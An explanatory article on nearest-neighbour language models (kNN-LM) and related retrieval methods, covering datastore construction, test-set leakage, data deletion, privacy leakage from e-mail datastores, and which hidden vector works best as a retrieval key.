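# Nearest-neighbour retrieval from training text in language models: datastores, key vectors and ScaNN search

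## How a language model can look up its training text

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to the next word of a text, given the words before it. Its developers train it on a large collection of text, and what it retains is stored in its parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model normally makes predictions without consulting the text again. With nearest-neighbour retrieval, it searches a store of contexts from its training text for those most similar to the current one, and shifts its prediction towards the words that followed them. The best-known version, from 2019, is called kNN-LM, short for "k-nearest-neighbour language model".

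### Prediction, hidden states and perplexity

Given the context "She took the morning train from Marseille to", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 0.40 and "Lyon" 0.10, and spread the other half over the rest of its vocabulary. The model predicts tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define as words or parts of words in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of their textbook on language processing. Most English tokens are close to whole words. To write text, the program draws a token from the distribution, appends it to the context and predicts again.

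Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each token enters the stack as a vector, a list of numbers, and every layer recomputes the vector at every position. Within a layer, self-attention first brings in information from earlier positions, and a feed-forward network then processes each position separately. The vector computed for a position at a given layer is called a hidden state. Because of self-attention, the hidden state at the last position summarizes the whole context so far.

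An output layer follows the last layer and holds one vector for each token in the vocabulary. It scores each token by taking the inner product of that token's vector with the final hidden state. A softmax then turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total.

Training reduces the loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true next token. If the train did go to Paris, a probability of 0.40 means a loss of 0.916. A probability of 0.01 would have meant a loss of 4.6, and certainty would have meant zero. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss over a test text, and lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 20 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Jurafsky and Martin (2026) point out in *Large Language Models*,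 a later chapter of the same book, that perplexity also depends on how the model cuts text into tokens. Two perplexities are comparable only when both models cut the text the same way, so the results below are best read as falls in perplexity within each experiment, not as levels to compare across papers.

### kNN-LM step by step

Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, start from an ordinary trained language model, the base model, and leave its parameters alone. They run it once over a text collection. At every position they save two things: a hidden state, which serves as the key, and the token that actually came next, which is the value. The resulting collection of key-value entries is the datastore. A training text of 103 million tokens gives 103 million entries, and since the pass involves no learning it costs only a fraction of one round of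 training on the same text. (The keys come from inside the final layer, and the exact spot matters more than one might expect.)

At prediction time the base model reads the current context and produces its usual probabilities. It also computes the same kind of hidden state that supplied the keys, and this vector becomes the query. A search then returns the k entries whose keys are closest to the query. Khandelwal and colleagues set k to 1,024 and measure closeness by squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in the two vectors. Checking all 103 million keys for every predicted token would be very slow, so the search is approximate.

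Next the distances have to become probabilities. Write q for the query, kᵢ and vᵢ for the key and value of the i-th neighbour, and d for the squared distance. The neighbours' probability for a token y is

$$p_{\text{kNN}}(y) = \frac{\sum_{i:\, v_i = y} \exp(-d(k_i, q))}{\sum_{j} \exp(-d(k_j, q))}$$

The neighbours' weights come from a softmax over their negative squared distances, so a neighbour's weight shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each extra unit of squared distance. The weights of neighbours with the same next token are added together.

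Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) observe in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* that the base model's output layer, like the datastore lookup, compares a hidden state with a set of vectors and applies a softmax. But the output layer has a single vector for "Paris", while the datastore has one for every time "Paris" occurs in the text. In their experiments, the datastore held roughly 5,000 times as many vectors as the output layer.

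On their own, though, the neighbours make a hopeless predictor. A thousand neighbours can name at most a thousand different tokens, and all the others get a probability of exactly zero. The first time the true token is one of those others, the loss is infinite, and so is the perplexity of the entire test. Xu and colleagues report an infinite perplexity for every neighbours-only variant they tried. Hence the last step, which blends the two sets of probabilities:

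$$p(y) = \lambda\, p_{\text{kNN}}(y) + (1-\lambda)\, p_{\text{LM}}(y)$$

Here p_LM is the base model's probability, and the interpolation weight λ sets how much the neighbours contribute to the final probability. Khandelwal and colleagues tuned λ on held-out text and found that 0.25 worked best for their main test.

Suppose the search in the example of the train from Marseille returns three neighbours, at squared distances of 1, 2 and 3, and their stored contexts continued with "Paris", "Paris" and "Lyon".

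| Next token in the stored text | Squared distance | exp(−distance) | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 1 | 0.368 | 0.665 |
| Paris | 2 | 0.135 | 0.245 |
| Lyon | 3 | 0.050 | 0.090 |

The two "Paris" entries together give a neighbour probability of about 0.91, compared with 0.40 from the base model. With λ = 0.25, the blended probability is 0.25 × 0.91 + 0.75 × 0.40, or about 0.53. If "Paris" is the true next token, the loss drops from 0.916 to 0.640. An equal drop on every token of a test text would cut perplexity by about 24%.

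The lookup can also make a prediction worse. Suppose the traveller was going to Nice, which the base model gave a probability of 0.05 and none of the three neighbours mention. The blend lowers that probability to 0.0375, and the loss rises by 0.288. This is the largest possible rise, because with λ fixed at 0.25 a token can lose at most a quarter of its base probability. There is no such limit on how far the loss can fall. The blend does better than the base model whenever the neighbours give the true token a higher probability than the base model did, and the improvement can be large where the base model was badly wrong.

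An example from Khandelwal and colleagues shows the asymmetry. The test passage describes a New Zealand rugby team's tour and breaks off at "Having made a significant impact on the". The true next word is "development", which the base model gave a probability of 0.124. The nearest stored context was a slightly different sentence about the same 1888–89 tour, also followed by "development", and it received 99.8% of the neighbours' weight. Other stored sentences also ended in "impact on the", including one about a club's arrival in a new competition that was followed by "district", but they received almost no weight, so the search was matching more than the last few words. With λ = 0.25, the blended probability is 0.34 and the loss falls by about 1.0, enough to offset the added loss from three complete misses.

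The method has changed little since then. *Does Episodic Memory Help Close the Lexical Frequency Gap* (Liu and Kim, 2026) examines how language models handle grammar in sentences with rare words. It uses the same four steps (compute the query, retrieve, weight by distance, blend) and keeps λ at 0.25.

### The first result, and what is odd about it

The main test used WikiText-103, a standard benchmark made of Wikipedia articles, with 103 million tokens for training and 250,000 for testing. The base model was a transformer with 16 layers and 247 million parameters, which is tiny by present standards. Adding the lookup, with no further training, lowered its test perplexity from 18.65 to 16.12, the best published result on the benchmark at the time. This is a drop in loss of about 0.146 per token, so the probability of the correct next token rose by about 16% on geometric average.

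The improvement is surprising because the datastore held the WikiText-103 training set, the same text the base model had learned from. If Khandelwal and colleagues had filled the datastore with new articles, an improvement would have been unsurprising, because the combined system would have had more information to use. But training had already adjusted the parameters many times to predict each of those 103 million tokens from its context, so the datastore contained no fact, name or phrase that the base model had not been trained on.

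Retrieval also lowers perplexity on text other than encyclopaedia articles, which might be unusually repetitive. When Khandelwal and colleagues repeated the experiment on a collection of books, perplexity fell from 11.89 to 10.89. Other models improve too. Xu and colleagues trained their own model, with 268 million parameters and a much smaller vocabulary of word pieces, and built the datastore from its training text. Its perplexity on WikiText-103 fell from 21.75 to 19.17. In 2026, Liu and Kim reported a drop from 13.68 to 11.60 for GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and a smaller drop from 14.88 to 14.30 for a small model trained on 50 million words of child-directed speech.

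The effect is real, at least for models of this size, but it is less clear from these experiments how far it extends to much larger ones. Xu and colleagues tested base models from 82 million to 774 million parameters and found that the weaker ones gained more.

Khandelwal and colleagues built the method on a guess that recognising similar contexts is easier for a network than producing the right next word from its parameters. Similarly, anyone who knows English can tell that "Dickens is the author of" and "Dickens wrote" call for the same continuations, even if they can't name any of his novels. If the guess is right, a model could recognise similar contexts well but predict the next word only moderately well, and a datastore would let it use the stronger ability to make up for the weaker one. The result fits the guess but does not establish it, and Xu and colleagues later traced much of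 the gain to less obvious causes.

### Caches of recent text

*Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) describes the immediate predecessor of kNN-LM, a cache that stores hidden states and looks them up. It relies on words recurring within a document. The paper reports that "tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words on Wikipedia's page about tigers, but only 0.0037% of the words in Wikipedia overall. The cache saves the hidden state and the next word for each recent position in the text the model is reading. To predict the next word, it compares the current hidden state with the saved ones by inner product, applies a softmax, adds up the weights of identical words and mixes the result with the base model's probabilities using a weight λ. This is the kNN-LM formula, apart from the inner product and a parameter that controls how sharply the cache favours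 close matches.

A cache and a kNN-LM datastore differ in the text they store. The cache holds a few hundred or a few thousand words from the current document, so it can help predict a name that appeared two paragraphs ago but not one that last appeared in a different article. The datastore contains the training text and nothing from the current document.

The continuous cache helped a transformer much less than it had helped an LSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. On WikiText-103, a cache of 2,000 words lowered the perplexity of Grave and colleagues' LSTM from 48.7 to 40.8. When Khandelwal and colleagues added a continuous cache to their transformer, perplexity fell only from 18.65 to 18.27. They attribute this to self-attention, which can already copy words from the recent context. This seems right, because a transformer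 can still look back at the recent context, but it needs the datastore to look back at the training set. With the cache and the datastore together, perplexity fell to 15.79, so the datastore was doing more than repeating recent words.

*Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (Grave, Cisse and Joulin, 2017) describes a method between the two. Its cache keeps every hidden state the model has produced since it began processing text. There may be millions of these, so it uses approximate search, by default for the 1,024 nearest. The cache was meant to keep an old model useful as its subject matter changed. A model trained on news from 2007 had a perplexity of 268.8 on news from 2011. A cache of recent words lowered this only to 265.2, while the unbounded cache lowered it to 214.3. The later kNN-LM uses a similar mechanism, but it fills its store from the training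 text in advance and adds nothing while processing new text.

The survey *Memory for Large Language Models* (Zhoubian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) classifies kNN-LM's memory as explicit, offline and long-term. It is explicit because it has a separate store with its own lookup, offline because the contents stay fixed during use, and long-term because they outlast any single document. The survey gives the three opposite labels to the vectors that a transformer keeps for attention over the current context.

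### Retrieval-augmented generation

Many readers will know retrieval from retrieval-augmented generation, a different technique used by chatbots that search documents before they answer. *Information Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes a system that first finds documents likely to help with a question and then has a language model generate an answer given those documents. A typical system puts the retrieved text in the prompt, the input that the model reads before it starts writing.

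The name "retrieval-augmented generation" comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words each. One network turned each passage into a vector, and a second did the same for the question. Both had already been trained to find passages that contain the answers to questions. A third network received the question and a retrieved passage as a single input and wrote the answer. Lewis and colleagues then trained the question network and the writing network further, together.

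kNN-LM has no second or third network, since the base model's own hidden states do the searching. More importantly, the base model never reads what the search finds. All that comes back from a neighbour is a distance and one token, and these affect the probabilities only after the base model has finished its own computation. A neighbour that continued with "Paris" can raise the probability of "Paris" and of nothing else. A passage in the prompt can do more than that, because the model can combine it with the question and with what it learned in training. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues' system answered correctly 11.8% of the time even when no retrieved passage contained the answer.

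Blending at the output takes up no room in the prompt and works with a base model that was never trained to use retrieved text. But it requires a new search for every token, so a kNN-LM runs 500 searches to write a 500-token answer. Lewis and colleagues' system can search once per question and write the whole answer from the results.

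## What goes into the datastore

A kNN-LM's datastore has an entry for every token of stored text, so the model has to search at every token it predicts. Other systems store longer pieces of text, search less often and cover far more text with the same number of entries. Developers of either kind of system also have to decide which text to store and how to keep the model from retrieving the answers during training or testing.

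### Tokens and chunks

Take a text of N tokens, w₁ to w_N, and let f be the function that turns a context into a vector. In kNN-LM, the i-th entry of the datastore is the pair

$$(k_i, v_i) = \big(f(w_1, \ldots, w_{i-1}),\; w_i\big)$$

The sentence about the train from Marseille gives one entry whose key represents "She took the" and whose value is "morning", another whose key represents "She took the morning" and whose value is "train", and so on. Each key also represents text from before the sentence, so the same sentence gets different keys in two different articles. For WikiText-103, Khandelwal and colleagues had the base model read at least 1,536 preceding tokens before they saved a key, and at least 512 for their other texts.

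Yogatama, de Masson d'Autume and Kong (2021), in *Adaptive Semiparametric Language Models*, built SPALM, which uses the same kind of entry. In one of their datasets, each character is a token, so the datastore has a separate entry for every letter, space and punctuation mark, 94 million in all.

RETRO, which Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens*, stores text in chunks of 64 tokens. Each entry's key represents one chunk, and its value is the text of that chunk and the next, 128 tokens in total. When RETRO reaches the end of a chunk, it searches for stored chunks that resemble that chunk and uses them, along with their continuations, to predict the next 64 tokens.

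The continuation is the more useful half of each entry. Borgeaud and colleagues trained versions of a small RETRO model that received only one half, and measured the loss on web pages in bits per byte. Without retrieval the loss was 0.987. It fell to 0.950 with the matching chunks alone, to 0.895 with the continuations alone, and to 0.822 with both. Using both reduced the loss by more than the two separate reductions combined, probably because the network can compare the matching chunk with the current text to determine how much weight to give the continuation.

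The choice of unit changes the number of keys by a factor of about 64.

| Text | Tokens, and keys at one per token | Keys at one per 64-token chunk |
|---|---|---|
| WikiText-103 training set | 103 million | 1.6 million |
| Wikipedia, as used for RETRO | 4 billion | 0.06 billion |
| The Pile, without duplicates | 207 billion | 3.2 billion |
| RETRO's largest datastore | about 1.75 trillion | about 28 billion |

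RETRO's largest datastore covers more than 400 times as much text as its copy of Wikipedia, but it needs only seven times as many keys as a token-level datastore for Wikipedia.

Chunks make matching coarser. RETRO starts a new chunk every 64 tokens, so "the morning train from Marseille to" may sit in the middle of a chunk about something else. RETRO also can't search again when a new name comes up halfway through a chunk. And a 128-token passage doesn't directly give a probability for the next token, so RETRO needs a network trained to use the passages it retrieves.

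### Which text to store

The simplest choice is the whole training set, as in SPALM and the main kNN-LM experiment. It suits testing whether a lookup helps a model with text it has already trained on. To study the effect of datastore size, Khandelwal and colleagues instead trained a base model on 100 million tokens of Wikipedia and filled its datastores with random samples from a copy of about 3 billion tokens. Perplexity kept falling as the sample grew. Since a random sample has roughly the same mix of subjects as the whole, the improvement came from the amount of text, not a change of topic.

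A datastore as large as RETRO's requires a choice about how much text to take from each source. Borgeaud and colleagues drew on a collection of more than 5 trillion tokens, 68% of it from books, but they trained on a mixture of 55% web pages, 25% books, 10% news, 5% Wikipedia and 5% computer code. During training, the datastore held 600 billion tokens in the same proportions. For evaluation, they stored 4% of the books and everything else in the collection, a total of 1.75 trillion tokens, about 8% of them from books.

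The RETRO models trained on only about 420 billion tokens, so even the smaller datastore contained a lot of text they had never trained on. This makes RETRO's gains less puzzling than the first kNN-LM result.

Wei, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Decoder at Scale*, went back to one entry per token and stored all 207 billion tokens of the deduplicated Pile, a public collection of web pages, books, scientific papers and code. This is about 2,000 times as many entries as in the first kNN-LM datastore. They used the datastore to train a network that imitates its lookups, and the finished network runs without the datastore.

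"Deduplicated" means that repeated documents have been removed from the collection. Duplicates do disproportionate harm in a datastore. If a web page exists in a thousand copies, they can fill nearly all of the 1,024 places in a list of neighbours, so the list mostly repeats one author's text.

### Keeping the answers out

A test document can have a near copy in the training data, as in one of Khandelwal and colleagues' examples. The test passage, about the Gallipoli campaign, says that thousands of people gather every Anzac Day at memorials in Australia, New Zealand and Turkey "to honour" those who fought. The base model gave "honour" a probability of 0.025, while the neighbours gave it 0.995. With λ = 0.25, the blended probability is 0.27, and the loss falls by about 2.4. The datastore added no information, because the base model had also trained on the near copy, but it made the copy far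 easier to use.

Borgeaud and colleagues tried to remove such copies by comparing every training document with every test document. For each pair, they estimated the share of distinct 13-token runs in either document that appeared in both, and removed the training document if the share was 0.8 or higher. They also removed WikiText-103's test articles from their copy of Wikipedia.

This catches wholesale copies, but the threshold is lenient. Two long articles that share only a paragraph, like the one on Gallipoli, score close to zero. A lightly edited copy of a whole document can also get through. Replacing one token in every hundred changes 13 of every 100 runs, which leaves 87 in common out of 113 different ones, a score of 0.77. Borgeaud and colleagues found leaks after filtering, including test passages that differed from stored ones only in their formatting, and measured how much these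 leaks contributed to the results.

Separating stored text from test text by date gives stronger protection against overlap. Yogatama and colleagues built one datastore from news published between January and October and tested on articles from December. Borgeaud and colleagues tested RETRO on 23 Wikipedia articles that were new or heavily revised in September 2021, after they had collected their data, and left out new articles that overlapped strongly with stored text. For the article on the novel *Great Circle*, the search returned passages about the critical reception of other books, which mentioned the magazine *Publishers Weekly*. RETRO then gave that name a much higher probability when it came up in the new article, even though the passages were not copies of the article's text.

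Systems that learn to use neighbours during training can retrieve the very text they are supposed to predict, because their training text is also in the datastore. kNN-LM avoids this problem, since it adds the lookup only after training. Suppose RETRO is learning to predict the sixth chunk of an article and searches with the fifth. The closest entry is the fifth chunk itself, at distance zero, and its stored continuation is the sixth chunk. The network would learn to copy that continuation, which would be useless on new text, where no such entry exists.

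Borgeaud and colleagues exclude every entry from the same document, not just the identical one, because parts of one article tend to resemble each other. The entry that begins with the sixth chunk, for example, may also rank high. This rule would not exclude a second copy of the article elsewhere in the datastore, which is another reason to remove duplicates.

Wei and colleagues use a narrower rule. They look up each of their 207 billion contexts in a datastore made from those same contexts, and discard the top match if its key equals the query. Suppose the train from Marseille went to Nice and the sentence is in the datastore. Its own entry has a distance of zero and so a weight of 1 before normalization, compared with a combined 0.553 for the three neighbours in the earlier example. Without the discard, "Nice" would get 64% of the neighbours' probability, although no other stored context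 continued that way, and "Paris" would drop from 0.91 to 0.32. A network trained on such targets would mostly relearn the ordinary next token and learn little about how similar contexts continue. The rule keeps the rest of the document in the datastore, so a name that an article is about to introduce can still turn up among the neighbours.

SPALM also retrieves neighbours for its own training tokens, and Yogatama and colleagues do not mention a rule for self-matches. On held-out text from WikiText-103, SPALM's closest neighbour had the right next token 33% of the time. With self-matches included, the figure during training would have been close to 100%, and the model would have learned to rely far too much on its neighbours.

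### Swapping the datastore

A base model can use a datastore made from any text it can read, so a developer can adapt it to a new kind of writing without further training. Khandelwal and colleagues trained a model on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia and tested it on books, where its perplexity was 34.84. When they ran the model once over a separate set of books, about 700 million tokens, and used the result as the datastore, perplexity fell to 20.47. A model trained on those books reached 11.89, so the datastore closed about half of the gap in loss between the two models.

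The best λ, the weight given to the neighbours, was 0.65 for the books, compared with 0.25 when the test text was of the same kind as the training text. This makes sense, since the base model's predictions were much worse on books. The higher λ also increases the loss added when none of the neighbours has the correct next token, from 0.288 to as much as 1.05.

### Deleting stored text

Min, Gururangan and colleagues (2023), in *SILO Language Models*, used a swap of this kind to separate text by legal risk. They trained their main base model, which has 1.3 billion parameters, on about 100 billion tokens that were either in the public domain or under permissive software licences, mostly computer code and legal documents. Riskier text, such as copyrighted books and private e-mails, went only into datastores. Each of the eight kinds of test text had its own datastore, with up to a billion entries.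 For comparison they used Pythia, a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on the Pile, much of which is under copyright. The results below are perplexities.

| Test text | SILO, no datastore | SILO with datastore | Pythia, no datastore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical notes | 19.0 | 6.6 | 13.1 |
| News | 23.3 | 8.0 | 12.0 |
| E-mails | 13.2 | 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Wikipedia | 20.3 | 14.5 | 9.1 |
| Books | 19.3 | 17.4 | 12.6 |
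| Average of all eight | 19.0 | 12.0 | 11.3 |

On average, the datastores closed 91% of the gap between SILO and Pythia, but this average makes SILO look stronger than it is. SILO beat Pythia easily on clinical notes and news but remained far behind on books and Wikipedia. Some of the largest gains may come from near copies in the datastore, since e-mails quote each other and clinical notes follow templates. SILO also had a datastore of the right kind for each test, while Pythia had none. Min and colleagues found that Pythia did better than SILO when both had datastores.

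They also replaced parts of SILO with Pythia to see where the remaining gap came from. Using Pythia for the base model's own predictions helped a lot, while using it to compute the keys and queries helped only a little. SILO could evidently recognise similar contexts in unfamiliar kinds of text even when it predicted the next word badly. This fits Khandelwal and colleagues' guess that recognising similar contexts is easier than predicting the next word.

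Min and colleagues used the seven Harry Potter novels to test the effect of deleting text from SILO's datastore. They measured the model's perplexity on each novel with two datastores of about a billion tokens of books, one that included the other six novels but not the one being tested, and one that included none of the series. Average perplexity was 17.4 without a datastore, 12.9 with the other six novels in it and 16.5 with the series removed. Removing the six novels therefore undid 80% of the improvement and required no retraining.

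The effect is so concentrated because the useful entries are specific. When the sixth novel mentions a mass breakout from Azkaban, the wizards' prison, the top match is a sentence from the fourth novel about someone sent there without trial. An operator can see which entry raised the probability of a word, and can credit the entry's owner or remove the entry.

Deleting text from the datastore removes its influence completely only if the model was never trained on it. In the original kNN-LM, the datastore and the training set are the same text, so removing an entry leaves whatever the parameters have learned from it. SILO avoids this by keeping the datastore text out of the training set, which also lets a text's owner allow lookups but refuse training. However, Min and colleagues acknowledge that an operator may still need legal permission to store copyrighted text, and that SILO can copy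 passages from the datastore into its output.

### Extracting stored text

Copying matters most when the stored text is private. In *Privacy Implications of Retrieval-Based Language Models*, Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested whether an outsider could recover such text. Their private text was about 500,000 e-mails by employees of the energy company Enron, and their base model was a small version of GPT-2. The attacker could ask the system to complete a text or give its perplexity, but had no access to the parameters or the datastore.

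Huang and colleagues ran two attacks to extract information from private e-mails. In the first, the attacker prompted the system with phrases that often come before a phone number, e-mail address or web address, and kept the 1,000 completions that looked most like memorised text. The researchers then counted the real identifiers from the e-mails in those completions. In the second, the attacker prompted the system with random web text and kept 5,000 completions. A completion counted as a recovered text if its overlap score with some private e-mail was above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

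| System | Perplexity on e-mails | Identifiers recovered | Texts recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 30.28 | 0 | 0 |
| Base model, further trained on the e-mails | 20.63 | 28 | 620 |
| Base model with an e-mail datastore | 18.41 | 35 | 591 |
| Further-trained model with an e-mail datastore | 16.12 | 54 | 656 |

A private datastore leaked seven more identifiers, five of them web addresses, but 29 fewer texts than further training on the same data did. These results only partly support Huang and colleagues' conclusion that the datastore leaks more. The datastore also predicted the e-mails better, so it was arguably more useful for a similar amount of leakage. The safer conclusion is that keeping private text out of the parameters does not keep it private if it is in the datastore, and that combining a private datastore with further training leaks most.

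Identifiers are fairly easy to protect because software can find them by their format. When Huang and colleagues replaced each one with a random public identifier of the same type, in both the datastore and the text used for further training, the attack recovered none and perplexity rose only from 16.12 to 16.38. When the model that made the predictions had instead trained on the original e-mails, the attack still recovered 16 to 23 identifiers, depending on the type of replacement.

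No such filter exists for confidential plans or gossip, because they have no fixed format. Huang and colleagues replaced the e-mail datastore with one made from Wikipedia while keeping the further-trained model. The attacker still recovered 561 texts, and perplexity rose to 21.46, which is worse than with no datastore. Retrieving more neighbours for each token lowered both perplexity and the number of identifiers recovered, because each e-mail then had less influence on the output.

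The risk also remains when a network trained to imitate the lookups replaces the datastore. Wei and colleagues trained one such network on biology texts and gave it the openings of 1,024 passages from its training data. It reproduced the next 16 tokens exactly for 49.7% of the passages, compared with 42.4% for a network of the same size trained on the same texts in the ordinary way.

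## Which internal vector serves as the key

A good key puts contexts with similar continuations close together and other contexts further away. Shared words are a poor guide to whether continuations will be similar. For the query "She took the morning train from Marseille to", a useful neighbour would be "He caught the night express from Marseille to", since both lead to the name of a destination. "She took the morning train from Marseille because" shares almost every word with the query, but its continuation would not help predict the destination. A transformer computes several vectors per layer for every position, and any of them could serve as the key, though some work much better than others.

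### Inside the last layer

Each layer receives one vector per position, x. Adding the result of self-attention to x gives a second vector, a, and adding the result of the feed-forward network to a gives the layer's output, y:

$$a = x + \text{Attention}(\text{norm}(x)), \qquad y = a + \text{FeedForward}(\text{norm}(a))$$

Here norm stands for layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's numbers from each of them and divides the results by their standard deviation. It then multiplies each coordinate by a factor and adds a constant, both learned in training.

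The last layer therefore has six candidate keys: x, a and y, each before or after normalisation. Each is a vector of 1,024 numbers. Khandelwal and colleagues built a WikiText-103 datastore from each candidate and tuned λ separately for each datastore.

| Vector used as key and query | Symbol | Validation perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model alone) | – | 17.96 |
| Input to the last layer | x | 17.14 |
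| The same, normalised | norm(x) | 16.76 |
| Sum after self-attention | a | 17.06 |
| The same, normalised (input to the feed-forward network) | norm(a) | 16.06 |
| Model output | y | 17.07 |
| The same, normalised | norm(y) | 17.01 |

Every key reduced the loss, but norm(a) reduced it more than twice as much as either version of the output. This is a little surprising, because the base model makes its own prediction from y, so one might expect y to carry the most information about the next token.

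Normalisation matters as much as position in the layer. Before normalisation, the three vectors give nearly the same perplexity, from 17.06 to 17.14. Normalising lowers it by 1.00 for a, 0.38 for x and 0.06 for y. Normalisation probably helps because a few coordinates with large values dominate the distances between unnormalised vectors, and the learned factors can shrink those coordinates. Khandelwal and colleagues did not test this explanation.

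The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the losing keys, because the scale of the vectors affects the result. Doubling every vector leaves the neighbours the same but quadruples the squared distances, so the softmax puts far more of the weight on the closest few. Dividing the distances by a constant, called the temperature, can correct for this, but Khandelwal and colleagues tuned only λ. Xu and colleagues later found that leaving the distances undivided was nearly optimal for the original kNN-LM, though it may not have been for the other five keys. Scale alone probably doesn't explain the gap, because in Xu and colleagues' tests a badly chosen temperature raised perplexity by at most 3.7%, while using a as the key did 6% worse than using norm(a).

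Khandelwal and colleagues also tried the second-last layer and found a similar pattern, with slightly worse results. They suggest that self-attention contributes more to representing the context, while the feed-forward network contributes more to predicting the next token.

### Euclidean distance, inner product and cosine similarity

Whether two keys count as close also depends on the measure used. Euclidean distance is the straight-line distance between two vectors. kNN-LM uses its square, which changes the softmax weights but not the ranking. The inner product multiplies corresponding coordinates and adds up the results, and a larger value means a closer match. Cosine similarity is the inner product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths (their Euclidean distances from zero). It depends only on direction, and equals 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at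 right angles.

These measures can disagree. Take the query (4, 3), which has length 5, and two stored keys, A and B.

| Key | Length | Squared distance to query | Inner product with query | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (3, 4) | 5 | 2 | 24 | 0.96 |
| B = (0, 10) | 10 | 65 | 30 | 0.60 |
| B shortened to (0, 5) | 5 | 20 | 15 | 0.60 |

A is much closer to the query by Euclidean distance. B has the larger inner product only because it is long, even though it points in a rather different direction. If B is scaled to the same length as A, A ranks first by all three measures. Euclidean distance and cosine similarity can also disagree. The key (8, 6) points in the same direction as the query, so its cosine similarity is 1, but its squared distance from the query is 25 and A is still nearer.

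Expanding the square shows why equal lengths settle the matter:

$$\|q - k\|^2 = \|q\|^2 + \|k\|^2 - 2\, q \cdot k$$

The query's length is the same for every key. If the keys also have equal lengths, only the last term varies, so the nearest key has the largest inner product and the largest cosine. The softmax weights differ, however, because squared distance includes twice the inner product. With the shortened B, A's squared distance is smaller than B's by 18, and its inner product is larger by 9. When keys have equal lengths, switching from squared distance to inner product has the same effect as doubling the softmax temperature.

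Layer normalisation makes vectors nearly equal in length. It first scales every vector of 1,024 numbers to length 32, the square root of 1,024. Its learned factors and constants then make the lengths vary again, but usually by less than in the raw vectors. The choice of similarity measure should therefore matter little for normalised keys.

### Attention or feed-forward vectors

Xu and colleagues tested this on WikiText-103 by comparing two keys under two measures. The first key, which they call the attention output, is taken after normalisation, so it is the same norm(a) that came first in the original comparison. The second is the output of the last feed-forward network, which the base model uses to make its prediction.

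| Key | Measure | Perplexity | Best λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 21.75 | – |
| Attention output | Squared Euclidean distance | 19.17 | 0.27 |
| Attention output | Inner product | 19.10 | 0.27 |
| Feed-forward output | Squared Euclidean distance | 20.73 | 0.065 |
| Feed-forward output | Inner product | 21.10 | 0.05 |

Using the attention output as the key again reduces the loss more than twice as much as using the feed-forward output. The choice of measure makes almost no difference with attention keys and slightly more with feed-forward keys. The best λ, which sets the neighbours' share of the final probability, is about a quarter as large with feed-forward keys as with attention keys, or less.

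Bhardwaj, Polovets and Sunkara (2022), in *Adaptation Approaches for Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, repeated the search for the best key with the 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. They built datastores of 10 million entries from Wikipedia and tested them on 100,000 tokens of unseen articles. They compared the output of the second-last layer with four vectors from the last layer: the normalised inputs to the attention and feed-forward networks, and the outputs of both. The normalised input to the feed-forward network again performed best, with a perplexity of 23.61. The true next token was among its 1,000 neighbours 86% of the time, more often than with any other key, and its λ was the highest, at 0.1. GPT-2 was an off-the-shelf model, not one trained for the experiment, so the result is not specific to one training run.

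The attention vector may have this advantage because it finds better neighbours, as Bhardwaj and colleagues' 86% suggests, or because its mistakes differ from the base model's. Xu and colleagues favour the second explanation, and point out that the gain was smallest when the lookup used the same vector and the same measure as the output layer. They also tested the vectors without a datastore, by training a separate output layer on each. The layer trained on attention vectors predicted worse alone, with a perplexity of 22.58 compared with 20.92, but better when blended with the base model, at 20.35 compared with 20.69. So at least part of the advantage comes from adding something the base model's own prediction lacks, though the attention vector could well find better neighbours too.

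Researchers have not fully settled on which vector to use. In 2026 Liu and Kim still used the normalised input to the last feed-forward network, with squared Euclidean distance. Wei and colleagues describe their keys only as hidden states from the final layer of Pythia-6.9B. Each key has 4,096 numbers, four times as many as an original kNN-LM key, so they had to compress the keys before searching.

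### Representation dispersion

Testing a key properly means building a datastore from it, which is expensive for a large model. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Predictive Power of Representation Dispersion in Language Models*, propose a shortcut. They take a sample of N text segments, save one vector E for each and average the cosine distance, 1 minus the cosine similarity, over all pairs:

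$$\bar{D} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i<j} \left( 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot E_j}{\|E_i\|\,\|E_j\|} \right)$$

The result, representation dispersion, is 0 if all the vectors point the same way and 1 if they are at right angles on average. The query and the two keys in the earlier example have pairwise cosine distances of 0.04, 0.40 and 0.20, so their dispersion is about 0.21.

Across several families of models, Li and colleagues found that final-layer vectors were more spread out for text that the model predicted well. This led them to suggest using the most spread-out vector as the kNN-LM key. For four GPT-2 models, they drew 512-token segments from WikiText-103 and took the vectors at the last token of each. The values below are for ten segments, averaged over ten random draws.

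| Model | Parameters | After attention | After feed-forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 82 million | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| GPT-2 small | 117 million | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| GPT-2 medium | 345 million | 0.66 | 0.19 |
| GPT-2 large | 774 million | 0.80 | 0.68 |

The measurement needs only ten segments, about 5,000 tokens, and using 100 instead changed no value by more than 0.03. It also correctly identifies attention vectors as the better keys. But this is weak evidence that dispersion predicts the best key, because there were only two candidates, the four models belong to one family, and Xu and colleagues had already published which one was better. Li and colleagues state that the most dispersed layer gives the best kNN-LM perplexity, but they report none for these models.

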